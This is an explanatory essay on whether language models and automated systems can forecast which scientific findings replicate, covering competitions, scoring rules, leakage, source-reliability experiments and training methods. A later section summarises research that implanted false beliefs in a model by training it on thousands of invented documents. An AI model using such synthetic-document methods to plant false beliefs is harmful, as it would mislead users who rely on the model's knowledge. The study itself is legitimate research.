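The largest public test of automated forecasts is the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a competition with three rounds. Teams received several hundred outcomes from past replications as training data. For each new claim, they received its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They submitted a probability that the claim would replicate in new data. Each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts per round, and only its best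 set counted.

In the first round, none of the ten teams beat a Brier score of 0.25 on 132 claims from the social and behavioral sciences. They all beat random numbers between 0 and 1, but those are easier to beat because they score about 0.33 on average. In the second round all 15 teams beat 0.25, and in the third 8 of 15 did.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for forecasts | October 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
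| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Origin of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams whose best entry beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the competition's first two rounds, reports that the median ROC-AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51 to 63 percent. Always answering "replicates" would have been right 52 percent of the time in the first round and 55 percent in the second, so the second round's median accuracy beat that simple rule by a modest 8 percentage points. The preprint also reports that "nearly all" models beat 0.25 in the second round. Every team could still have succeeded, because each needed only one of its three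 entries to do so.

### What moved the scores

A Brier score can improve in two ways, and a standard breakdown separates them. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ claims with probability $p_k$, of which a share $h_k$ replicate, and $h$ is the share of all $N$ claims that replicate. Then

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-h_k)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(h_k-h)^2+h(1-h)$$

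The first term is the calibration error, which grows as the stated probabilities get further from the actual replication rates. The second is resolution, which grows as the groups' replication rates differ more from one another. It is subtracted because higher resolution means better predictions. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the claims. It was between 0.247 and 0.249 in all three rounds, so by this measure the rounds were about equally hard.

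A system can have some information about which claims will replicate and still fail to beat a Brier score of 0.25, which is what assigning 0.5 to every claim would earn. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.8 to half of the claims and 0.2 to the other half, and 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second replicate. Its ROC-AUC is 0.60, which is better than chance, but its Brier score is 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25, or 0.28, which is worse than 0.25. If it had assigned 0.6 and 0.4 instead, its ROC-AUC would be the same and its Brier score would be 0.24.

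In the first round, the systems seemed to have very little ability to predict replication, since claims replicated about half of the time whether the systems had rated them likely or unlikely to do so. This is odd because the teams had p-values, which were related to replication in the projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled. Either the systems used the p-values badly or the p-values were less informative for this set of claims.

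Both components improved in the second round. According to the Center for Open Science, actual replication rates rose with the stated probabilities and came fairly close to them, though the claims with the highest scores replicated less often than forecast. Scores centered on about 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and nearer 0.6 for those that replicated, so the two groups still overlapped a great deal.

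In the third round, the systems ranked claims nearly as well as in the second, but their calibration was worse, especially for the claims they were most confident about. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had learned from the earlier rounds to expect a replication rate of over 50 percent, but the rate in the third was 46 percent. That can explain only a little of the miscalibration. If a system's forecasts averaged 0.55, overestimating the rate by 0.09 would add about 0.008 (0.09²) to its Brier score. Several teams' scores were worse by much more than that, so some of them must have had other problems, perhaps because what they had learned from SCORE's claims didn't carry over to health behavior.

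With only 41 claims, luck also affects the scores. A well-calibrated system that assigns a probability of 0.65 to half of the claims and 0.35 to the rest has a ROC-AUC of 0.65, about the median for the second round, and an expected Brier score of 0.23. By chance, it would score 0.25 or worse about 15 percent of the time on 41 claims, compared with 3 percent on 130. Since all the teams forecast the same claims, an unlucky set would worsen many of their scores at once.

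The Center for Open Science says automated forecasts need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. Prediction markets scored about 0.20 on the 103 older findings. According to the preprint, the top models in the second round did about as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison, so the best systems may already be close to human forecasters on this material.

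### Did the released outcomes teach the systems to discount?

After the first round, the Center for Open Science gave teams the 132 outcomes to train on, and the forecasts then improved sharply. The systems may have learned from these replication results which claims to discount. If so, this would be some of the best available evidence that training on replication data works.

Too much else changed at the same time. Seven of the 15 teams in the second round were new. They can't account for the whole improvement, because all eight returning teams also went from scores above 0.25 to scores below it. But the returning teams were free to rebuild their systems between rounds. They had also just learned that a constant forecast of 0.5 had beaten everyone, which gave them a strong reason to make less extreme forecasts, and they could do that without their systems learning anything about research.

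More cautious forecasts would improve calibration but not ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the forecasts, so caution does not explain the rise from 0.53 to 0.66. Better training data may explain it, because the 132 outcomes came from the same program as the new claims and may have been more useful than their number suggests. The methods may also have improved, or the new claims may have been easier to tell apart. For a single system, ROC-AUC on 130 claims has a standard error of about 0.05, so a change of 0.13 between two different sets of claims is suggestive but not conclusive. Taking the median over many teams removes only some of this noise, because the teams all forecast the same claims.

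The third round doesn't support the simple explanation either. Teams had the outcomes of both earlier rounds by then and did worse, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because the subject matter was new and there were few claims.

A direct test would take fairly few resources. A team could train the same system twice, once with the first-round outcomes and once without, and score both versions on the second-round claims. Comparing both with a forecast based only on p-values, like the one described earlier, would show whether the system had learned anything beyond the strength of the original statistics.

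It is also unclear what the competition's results show about language models. The Center for Open Science said only that the methods might have included them, along with agents and other kinds of machine learning. The rules require teams to publish detailed descriptions of their methods at the end, but there seems to be no public account of which entries used language models or how. The center also promised a fuller analysis for the fall of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. Until it does, the results are evidence only about automated forecasting in general, because a winning entry might have been a language model that read each paper closely or a small statistical model with the p-value and sample size as inputs.

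### Asking simulated participants

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had models play the participants in 14 experiments from Many Labs 2 instead of asking them for forecasts. Nine of the experiments had replicated with people and five had not. In one experiment, participants say whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20 on an item, and people are more willing to do so when the item is cheap. The team collected 1,000 simulated responses for each experimental setup. If the simulated effect was significant and in the original direction, they counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate.

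They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted successes that really replicated) with recall (the share of real successes that the method predicted). In the formula below, $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The highest score they emphasize is 0.77, from Mistral 7B, a small open model. The score covers only 11 studies because some simulations produced unusable answers. The reported precision and recall imply that the model predicted eight of the 11 outcomes correctly: it identified five of the seven studies that had replicated and wrongly predicted that one of the other four would.

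A program that did no analysis and answered "replicates" for all 11 studies would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 7/11, for an F1 of 0.78. The best simulation had a slightly lower F1, which is the paper's main measure. Its accuracy was a little higher, at 73 percent compared with 64, but that is a difference of only one study. Saynova and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of model and temperature, and the best of 15 will look good partly by luck.

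Most of the simulations predicted too few successful replications. In many runs, all the predicted successes did replicate, but the models missed half or more of the findings that replicated. If models simply repeated the claims of the psychology literature, they should also have reproduced the findings that failed to replicate, and mostly they didn't. This is only a hint, because no run included more than five failed findings. In the larger set of simulated experiments by Cui and colleagues, by contrast, models usually found effects where the original studies had found none.

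The models' caution may also come from a lack of variation in their answers. At low temperatures they often gave nearly the same answer every time, which made it impossible to calculate an effect, and Saynova and colleagues counted these cases as predicted failures. When the answers varied slightly, some effects were too large. Twelve exceeded 4 standard deviations and one reached 21.6, while nothing in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2. The prediction can therefore depend on temperature, a sampling setting that has nothing to do with people. In three cases, changing it turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

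### When the outcome is already in the training data

Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, well before any model in that study was trained, so the training data could have included reports of both the original experiments and their replications. Simulated participants don't report those results, but training on them might still affect the participants' answers.

Leakage of this kind is a bigger problem when researchers ask a model for a probability directly. Suppose half of the claims in a test replicated. A model remembers the outcomes of one claim in five and answers 0.5 for all the others. Its Brier score is

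$$0.2\times 0+0.8\times 0.25=0.20$$

This just reaches the Center for Open Science's target, and if the model remembered three claims in ten, it would score 0.175, better than the prediction markets. Yet the model can't forecast anything. It would be right to use what it remembers about ego depletion, but it would be no help with a paper that nobody has retested.

The first two rounds of the competition were well protected against leakage, because the deadlines fell before SCORE published its results in April 2026. The same claims are now much less suitable for testing a language model, because its training text may include the outcomes and a web search could retrieve them. The 30 claims in the hybrid markets have the same problem. Researchers who reuse such claims could compare a model's accuracy on replications published before and after its training data ended. They could also prompt the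 model separately for details of each study, although a result in the training data may affect its predictions even when prompting doesn't reveal it.

It is safer to test models on outcomes that are not yet known. In the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, teams will forecast the results of randomized trials from the trials' pre-analysis plans. The pilot has a $500,000 prize pool. The trials are new social science studies, not replications, but forecasting them would use the same skill of judging how large an effect is likely to be before seeing the data. The tournament's website also says that models trained on the published literature "inherit" publication bias, but it cites research on publication bias itself, not a test of models.

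### Rerunning an analysis is a different check

AI agents can already do part of the work of checking papers. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models reanalyze the data from 180 published studies and compared the results with the published findings. They recommend such systems for screening large numbers of papers but not as a substitute for expert judgment. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can rebuild an analysis from the paper's description and the original data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers more of what a true replication needs, including finding new data, designing the study and interpreting its results.

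Reproducing a result from the same data can expose coding errors, misreported numbers and analyses that don't match their description, but it can't reveal that the sample was unusual, because it uses the same people. An agent that correctly reanalyzed the data from the 847 New Zealanders in the 2003 study of 5-HTTLPR should find the same interaction between the gene and stress, even though much larger samples later failed to show it. In SCORE, papers reproduced much more often than they replicated, so a model that learned to accept every finding whose numbers can be reproduced would still accept many claims that fail to replicate.

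## Can models be taught to discount weak literatures?

Developers and users can try to make a model discount doubtful findings in several ways, which differ in what they change.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| State a base rate or a source's reliability | The prompt | A success rate for similar claims |
| Look up replications and retractions | The prompt | A record of the particular claim |
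| Train on outcomes | How the model turns evidence into a probability | Many claims with known outcomes |
| Add failures, remove claims or label sources | What the model learns from text | Control over the training text |

### Stating how reliable a source is

The simplest method is to tell the model how often similar claims turn out to be true. *OptimismBench* found that the skew disappeared in everyday scenarios when the prompt stated a base rate. Igoe and colleagues told models in their biology test, EDB-Bio, to start from a probability of 0.5, the true base rate. Calibration improved modestly, but the models became worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

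Models also differ in how they respond to information about a source's reliability. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the prompt described a source as correct 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time, and the source then suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each model followed the suggestion.

| Model | "20% reliable" | "50% reliable" | "90% reliable" |
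|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT's small response could make sense if it already assigned high probability to the right answers. Qwen's response is harder to defend, because it followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a more reasonable pattern, in which models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

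Bayes' rule gives the correct response exactly. Suppose a source picks the right answer to a four-option question with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. Its suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

$$\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

The factor is 27 at $r$ = 0.9. It is 1 at $r$ = 0.25, so the suggestion should change nothing, and 0 at $r$ = 0, which rules out the suggested answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models with a source of this kind. Both moved toward the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 25 percent, and even when it was 0 percent. On average, they moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent.

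Mentioning a claim can therefore raise a model's confidence in it, even if the prompt says that the source is worthless. A user who pastes in an abstract and warns that such studies rarely replicate might get a more confident answer than if they had left the abstract out.

Vaguer signals are even less dependable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) gave models the same piece of evidence, worded either as something a person had "learned" or as something "someone said". The hearsay wording moved the models less, as it should, but moved them in the wrong direction more often.

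A model may fail to discount a weak source because it misjudges the source or because it doesn't apply its own judgment. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) separated these two causes by asking models to rate each source before they updated their beliefs. The size of the update correlated only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability, but 0.46 with the model's own rating. Much of the problem was therefore inaccurate ratings, which could be fixed by giving the model accurate ones. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

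Repetition can also outweigh a source's reliability, which matters when hundreds of papers repeat the same finding. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites evidence that models prefer institutional sources to individuals and social media when the two conflict, but that this preference reverses once the less credible source's claim appears several times. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility taught models to ignore repetition while keeping their preferences between sources. These experiments used synthetic facts. The preferences that models stated also often differed from the ones they acted on, so asking a model whether it distrusts small studies is a poor way to find out.

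### Looking up replications and retractions

A replication record applies to a single claim, unlike a base rate, which applies to a whole class of them. The open-scholarship group FORRT has collected replication records for more than 600 effects from 22 disciplines. One entry in its *Reversals & Replications* covers "professor priming", the idea that thinking about professors improves people's scores on a trivia test. In the original experiments, people who had thought about professors did 13 percent better than those who had thought about soccer hooligans. Replications with a combined 4,493 participants found a difference of 0.02 percent. Any model that can read a table could use that entry to lower its confidence in the effect.

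The list is also a good illustration of what can go wrong. Volunteers compiled it, and FORRT warns that they have not consistently validated the data. The entry for a study of physical distance and emotional closeness says that the effect explained 9 percent of the variation, and converts this to 0.10 standard deviations. For two groups of equal size, the usual conversion gives about 0.63:

$$d=2\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{1-0.09}}\approx 0.63$$

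The contributor seems to have left out the square root and the doubling. The same mistake affects one of the replications, which the entry lists as 0.01 where the formula gives 0.20. A model that retrieved this entry would report that a very small effect had shrunk further, when a fairly large one had shrunk by two thirds.

Verdicts can be unreliable too. The list marks "elderly priming", the claim that hearing about old age makes people walk more slowly, as "reversed". FORRT defines a reversed effect as one whose direction has flipped. But the effect sizes listed below that verdict, 0.10 from a replication and 0.61 from a meta-analysis, are both positive. A system should therefore retrieve the estimates and sample sizes as well as the verdict. For validated data, FORRT recommends two successor databases, the FORRT Replication Database and the FORRT Library of Replication Attempts.

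Such errors could easily reach users. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, the official output of a lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources tested, even though it endorsed a wrong answer.

A missing record is also easy to misread. FORRT's list concentrates on failures and covers only a small part of the literature. Suppose that 360 of 1,000 published findings would replicate and that a database lists 50 of the failures. An unlisted finding then has a 38 percent chance of replicating (360 in 950), compared with 36 percent before the search. A model that treated "no failed replications found" as an endorsement would be greatly overconfident.

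Retractions are simpler to look up because the Retraction Watch database records them by paper. But people usually ask about a claim, such as whether green coffee extract reduces obesity, so a system has to find the papers behind the claim, check each one, and work out whether the claim has other support. Using a retraction notice may be easier than finding it. GPT-4o-mini gave very low quality ratings to the two articles whose retraction notices were in the prompt, though this is only weak evidence about how much a retrieved notice would change a model's confidence in a claim.

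### Why some scoring rules reward honesty

A model can't look up replication results for findings that nobody has retested, so it needs some general skill at judging them. One way to teach this skill is to reward the model for accurately forecasting many outcomes, but the reward has to be chosen carefully.

Suppose a model's information justifies a probability of $q$ that a claim holds up, and it states $p$. The formula used earlier to show the cost of excessive doubt applies here too, and gives an expected Brier score of

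$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The model can change only the first term, which is smallest when $p=q$. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Many reasonable-looking rules lack it. The next table compares the Brier score with the plain distance between forecast and outcome, for a model whose information justifies 0.7. Lower is better in both columns.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance from the outcome |
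|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Training on the unsquared distance between the model's stated probability and the outcome would teach it to state certainty whenever it gave a claim a better than even chance of being true. Rewarding only correct verdicts would not teach calibration either, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same verdict.

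A proper scoring rule trains a model to give accurate probabilities only for the outcome recorded in its training labels. A model trained to forecast whether psychology papers report support for their first hypothesis would learn to give a probability of about 0.96 on average, and one trained on the replication outcomes from the 2015 project would learn to give about 0.36. Both would be calibrated, but the first would be calibrated to a rate inflated by publication bias.

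### What the biology models learned

Igoe and colleagues published the largest relevant training experiment in October 2026. They built 96,000 training hypotheses, 32,000 in each of three domains, and a separate test set of 6,000. The hypotheses concern how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes particular cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. For each hypothesis, the model sees up to 16 related results, some of them irrelevant, and states a probability.

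They post-trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in several ways. The best version by Brier score was a classifier, which outputs a single number instead of text. They trained it with a logarithmic score, which, like the Brier score, is strictly proper.

| Brier score | Drug effects | Gene dependency | Genetic associations | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
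| Claude Opus 5 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.363 | 0.286 | 0.351 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Trained classifier | 0.206 | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

On average, both frontier models did significantly worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25. But Claude Opus 5 comfortably beat that forecast on genetic associations.

The last column shows how much of the problem was just the scale of the probabilities. Igoe and colleagues adjusted each model's log-odds with two fitted numbers per domain, a multiplier and a constant:

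$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

This left the ranking of hypotheses almost unchanged but lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 0.277 to 0.200, more than three quarters of the way to the classifier's original score. The adjustment requires known outcomes from the same domain, though probably not many. The error from estimating a field's success rate $h$ with $n$ outcomes adds $h(1-h)/n$ to the expected Brier score, or at most 0.0025 with 100 outcomes. A few hundred replications could therefore correct much of the error in a model's average confidence, even if they are far too few to teach it biology or psychology.

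The classifier's high score on genetic associations also needs some discounting, because it is weak evidence that the classifier had learned to weigh studies. Without any evidence, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73, and the evidence added only 0.05. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability to neighboring variants, which people tend to inherit together, so the result for one is a strong clue to the result for another. Also, 53 percent of the test associations had appeared as evidence somewhere in the training data. Removing the overlapping cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores across the domains by at most 0.005, so memorization of those exact results wasn't the main reason for the gains.

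Training on outcomes has also helped a model predict which of two research ideas will perform better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) gave models two ideas for improving a language-processing system and asked which had scored higher on a given benchmark. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 10,600 pairs was right 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. Before training, it had scored 30 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to give usable answers. The study's labels come from public leaderboards, which mostly leave out ideas that nobody thought worth submitting.

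### When is a low probability underconfident?

None of the labels in EDB-Bio comes from a project that set out to replicate published claims. A drug hypothesis counts as supported if one held-out measurement is significant, large enough and in the right direction. A genetic hypothesis counts as supported if an association in the right direction passes the strict genome-wide threshold. About 85 percent of the unsupported genetic hypotheses are associations that missed this threshold, and some of those are probably real.

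The equal split of labels in the test matters even more, because only about 10 percent of all valid pairings of a gene and a cancer cell line in the source data are dependencies. Suppose some evidence multiplies the odds of a dependency by 9. It should raise a model's estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent for a pairing drawn at random, but from 50 percent to 90 percent for a pairing in the balanced test. A model that was perfectly calibrated for random pairings would therefore look badly underconfident in the test.

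This can't be the whole explanation, since telling models to start from 0.5 helped only somewhat. But it means that "underconfident on EDB-Bio" and "overconfident about candidate genes" could both be true of the same model. If a test has a success rate of $h$ and the model will be used where the rate is $h'$, its odds can be converted:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{h'/(1-h')}{h/(1-h)}$$

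For example, a trained model's probability of 0.8 in the balanced test becomes 0.31 where only 10 percent of hypotheses are true. The conversion assumes that true hypotheses are similar in the two settings, and that false ones are too.

The models also overreacted to new results, even though the probabilities they gave were low. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's log-odds with how far it should have, given the outcomes. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a smaller slope means they were too big. Every model had a slope below 1, from 0.13 for untrained Qwen3, whose updates were about eight times too large, to 0.89 for the best trained version, with the frontier models in between. Randomness in the models' answers makes the slopes of text-writing models look somewhat worse than they are. Still, a model that starts out cautious and then updates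 too far after one significant result could overclaim about the isolated findings that deserve the most doubt.

### What carried over to an unseen domain

To see whether the skill was general, Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third. They measured how much of the improvement from full training remained, separating calibration error from resolution, as can be done for replication forecasts.

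| Domain left out of training | Untrained Brier | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Resolution gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic associations | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

In an unseen domain, the classifiers kept most of their calibration gain but almost none of their resolution gain. They used a more sensible range of probabilities but were only about as good as an untrained model at sorting hypotheses. Only the classifier for gene dependency did better than a constant 0.5.

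Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration result may be partly an artifact, because all three domains have a 50 percent success rate. A model that learned to center its forecasts on 0.5 would look calibrated in any of them. In a field where 36 percent of claims hold up, this centering would add about 0.02 to the model's Brier score, and in a field where 1 percent do, it would add 0.24.

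The systems in the last round of the Predicting Replicability Challenge showed the opposite pattern. They ranked claims in a new subject area nearly as well as before but were less well calibrated. With only 41 claims this could be chance, but the difference from EDB-Bio makes sense. Knowing which genes lung cancer cells need helps little in judging a genetic association, but replication forecasts in different fields can use the same clues, such as the p-value and the sample size, even though the success rate varies. Training on replications might therefore transfer better than EDB-Bio suggests, provided someone adjusts the average forecast for each field.

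### Adding failures and removing claims

Developers could change the text a model learns from instead of training it to judge claims. Lee argues for publishing far more failures, partly so that models can learn from them. He cites a 2025 study in which Toniato and colleagues added failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data and found that it predicted reactions more accurately.

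Chemistry is a favorable case because a failed reaction is usually informative, whereas a null result from a small study often isn't. Suppose a hypothesis has even odds of being true. If a study with 20 percent power finds nothing, that probability falls only to 46 percent. If the study has 95 percent power, it falls to 5 percent. A model trained on text that described both results as "no effect found" would learn to dismiss many true hypotheses.

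Lee proposes sorting failures into those caused by flawed methods, null results from sound studies, and those that could be either. This distinction would help, although nobody has shown that people can apply it consistently or that it improves a model. The shortage of written-up failures is another problem. According to one study Lee cites, researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results from a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation.

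The reverse approach is to remove claims that have failed. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* tested methods of "unlearning", which train a model to stop giving particular answers while preserving the rest of its knowledge. One of its datasets contains 141 claims from 91 retracted papers. The team wrote several kinds of questions about each claim and split them into two sets. They trained the model to forget one set and then tested it on both, because a model that had lost the claim itself should fail on both.

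The model had mostly lost only the questions it was trained to forget. When the team used one method to train OLMo-3-7B on the first set, its exact answers fell from 88 to 45 percent on that set but only from 85 to 78 percent on the second. More forgetting carried over when they trained it on the second set, which lowered its score on the first from 88 to 55 percent. A different method made Llama 3 8B forget much more widely, with its score falling from 85 to 33 percent on the trained set and from 76 to 13 percent on the other. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped from 65 to 51 percent, which is a large loss for the sake of forgetting 141 claims.

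To discount a finding well, a model needs both the original claim and its later history, so even perfect removal would be the wrong goal for most failed findings. Without the 5-HTTLPR literature, for example, a model's answers couldn't include a warning that the effect had disappeared in large samples. Answers about the variant would have to rely on the model's general estimate for claims about genes and depression, which might be just as overconfident.

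### Labels in the training text

A gentler alternative is to keep the text and mark how reliable it is. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that models can learn such marks. The researchers trained a small model on questions and answers about famous people, with nonsense words in place of their names. Other training examples defined the nonsense words, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second never did.

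The team then trained the model on new definitions, all correct, with no questions to check them against. The model later answered questions about the new people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, although no one had explained the tags.

The effect was small. It grew with model size and with how consistently the tags tracked reliability, and it depended on word order in the definitions. In a more direct test, where the model had to say who the nonsense word referred to, it did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the team could not explain why.

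In scientific text, the equivalent of a tag might be a sample size or the phrase "Registered Report". A model could learn that small candidate-gene studies deserve little weight, but only if its training text often includes whether later studies supported their claims. By the rough estimate given earlier, only about 6 percent of the papers citing the classic ego-depletion experiment also cited its large failed replication, so natural text provides a much weaker signal than the tags did.

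Developers could put a warning at the top of each discredited paper. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Believe It or Not*. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false claims by training it on 40,000 invented documents per claim, such as news stories and textbook passages that treated the claim as true. The claims ranged from plausible (a golfer turning down a contract) to absurd (gravity following an inverse cube law).

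In one version, every document opened with a statement that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. In another, the documents also identified which details were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but made little or no difference for the more plausible ones, even though the model easily recognized the documents as untrustworthy when asked about them directly. Making the source look more credible also had little effect.

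This is a bad sign for warning labels, because nearly all failed findings in psychology and genetics are plausible. But it does not test ordinary scientific corrections. Each document still argued for the claim below its warning, as a retracted paper does below its "retracted" stamp. A replication report presents data against the claim throughout, and a model may learn more from that than from a warning.

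The tag experiment may have turned out differently because its tag had a track record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was trained on many examples in which one tag went with wrong answers, while Slocum and colleagues' model was given a written warning with no evidence to support it. A developer could combine the two approaches by first training a model on documents that carry warnings and make claims that other text plainly contradicts.

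A more hopeful use of the method is to implant true claims. For example, a developer could generate documents that describe a finding together with its failed replication. The variety of the documents seems to matter. Holding the number of documents constant, Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of a single text worked about as well as varied documents when they asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when the claim bore only indirectly on a task. If corrections behave the same way, training a model on a single replication report might teach it to answer "did ego depletion replicate?" without affecting its advice about willpower.

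### Training on replications, testing on an unseen field

Researchers could put these pieces together in an experiment that trains a model on replication outcomes from some fields and tests it on another. It might go like this:

1. Collect replication attempts from several fields, with the original claim, its statistics, and the replication's estimate and standard error.
2. Set one field aside completely, including papers from other fields that share its authors or its datasets.
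3. Train one copy of the model on the real outcomes, and another on the same claims with the outcomes shuffled. The second copy shows how much improvement comes merely from practice at stating probabilities.
4. Compare both on the unseen field with the untrained model, with a constant forecast, and with a forecast based only on p-values.
5. Repeat with each field left out in turn.

Contested verdicts are a problem at the first step, because one replication can count as a success by one criterion and a failure by another. Forecasting the size of the effect avoids choosing. Suppose a model states its best guess $m$ at the true effect and its uncertainty $s$, and the replication finds $y$ with a standard error of $\sigma$. If errors follow a normal curve, a proper score (lower is better) is

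$$\ln(s^2+\sigma^2)+\frac{(y-m)^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a model expects an effect of 0.4 with an uncertainty $s$ of 0.1, and a replication finds 0.1. If the replication was small, with a standard error of 0.3, the model scores only 0.9 points worse than one that had expected 0.1. If it was large, with a standard error of 0.05, the difference is 7.2 points. Weak replications therefore have little effect on the score, and nobody has to decide whether they failed. When the dispute is about changed conditions, the model can increase $s$ to allow for real differences between settings.

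The choice of claims is harder to fix. Replication teams tend to pick findings that are famous, cheap to repeat or already under suspicion. If a collection overrepresents failures but is otherwise typical, the odds conversion given earlier can correct a model's forecasts. For example, if 20 percent of the training claims replicated but 50 percent of ordinary claims would, a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.5. If teams chose the claims because they were surprising, the model may instead learn to discount surprising claims, and adjusting the average will not undo that. Random samples of the literature, such as the one SCORE started from, are more useful per claim than lists of well-known failures.

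The shortage of replications hinders testing more than calibration. The well-calibrated system in the earlier example gave 0.65 to half of the claims and 0.35 to the rest. Showing reliably that its Brier score is better than 0.25 would take roughly 320 claims, but the three rounds of the Predicting Replicability Challenge scored only 303 in total. Leaving out each field in turn helps because the results can be pooled, but the pooled result measures performance on unseen fields in general, not on genetics or nutrition in particular.

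Genetics would be a useful field to hold out because it contains both candidate-gene studies, which replicate very poorly, and genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which replicate very well. Pass-or-fail labels would nearly erase this contrast, because GWAS variants have such tiny effects that most of those tested in the large 2019 study of depression failed too. If models were scored on effect sizes instead, one that expected those tiny effects would score well, and one that believed the candidate-gene papers would score badly.

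Including sound claims in the test set also shows whether the model is discounting everything. The set should contain enough claims of a kind that usually holds up, such as comparisons between patients and healthy people, to make this clear. Each type of study needs a separate score, because an overall score could improve even if the model did worse on strong claims.

Finally, the researchers would have to ask the trained model ordinary questions, such as whether a genetic variant raises the risk of depression, and compare its wording with its forecasts. Training on probabilities rewards only the number the model outputs, so a model can learn to give a claim a probability of 0.1 while still describing it in prose as established.
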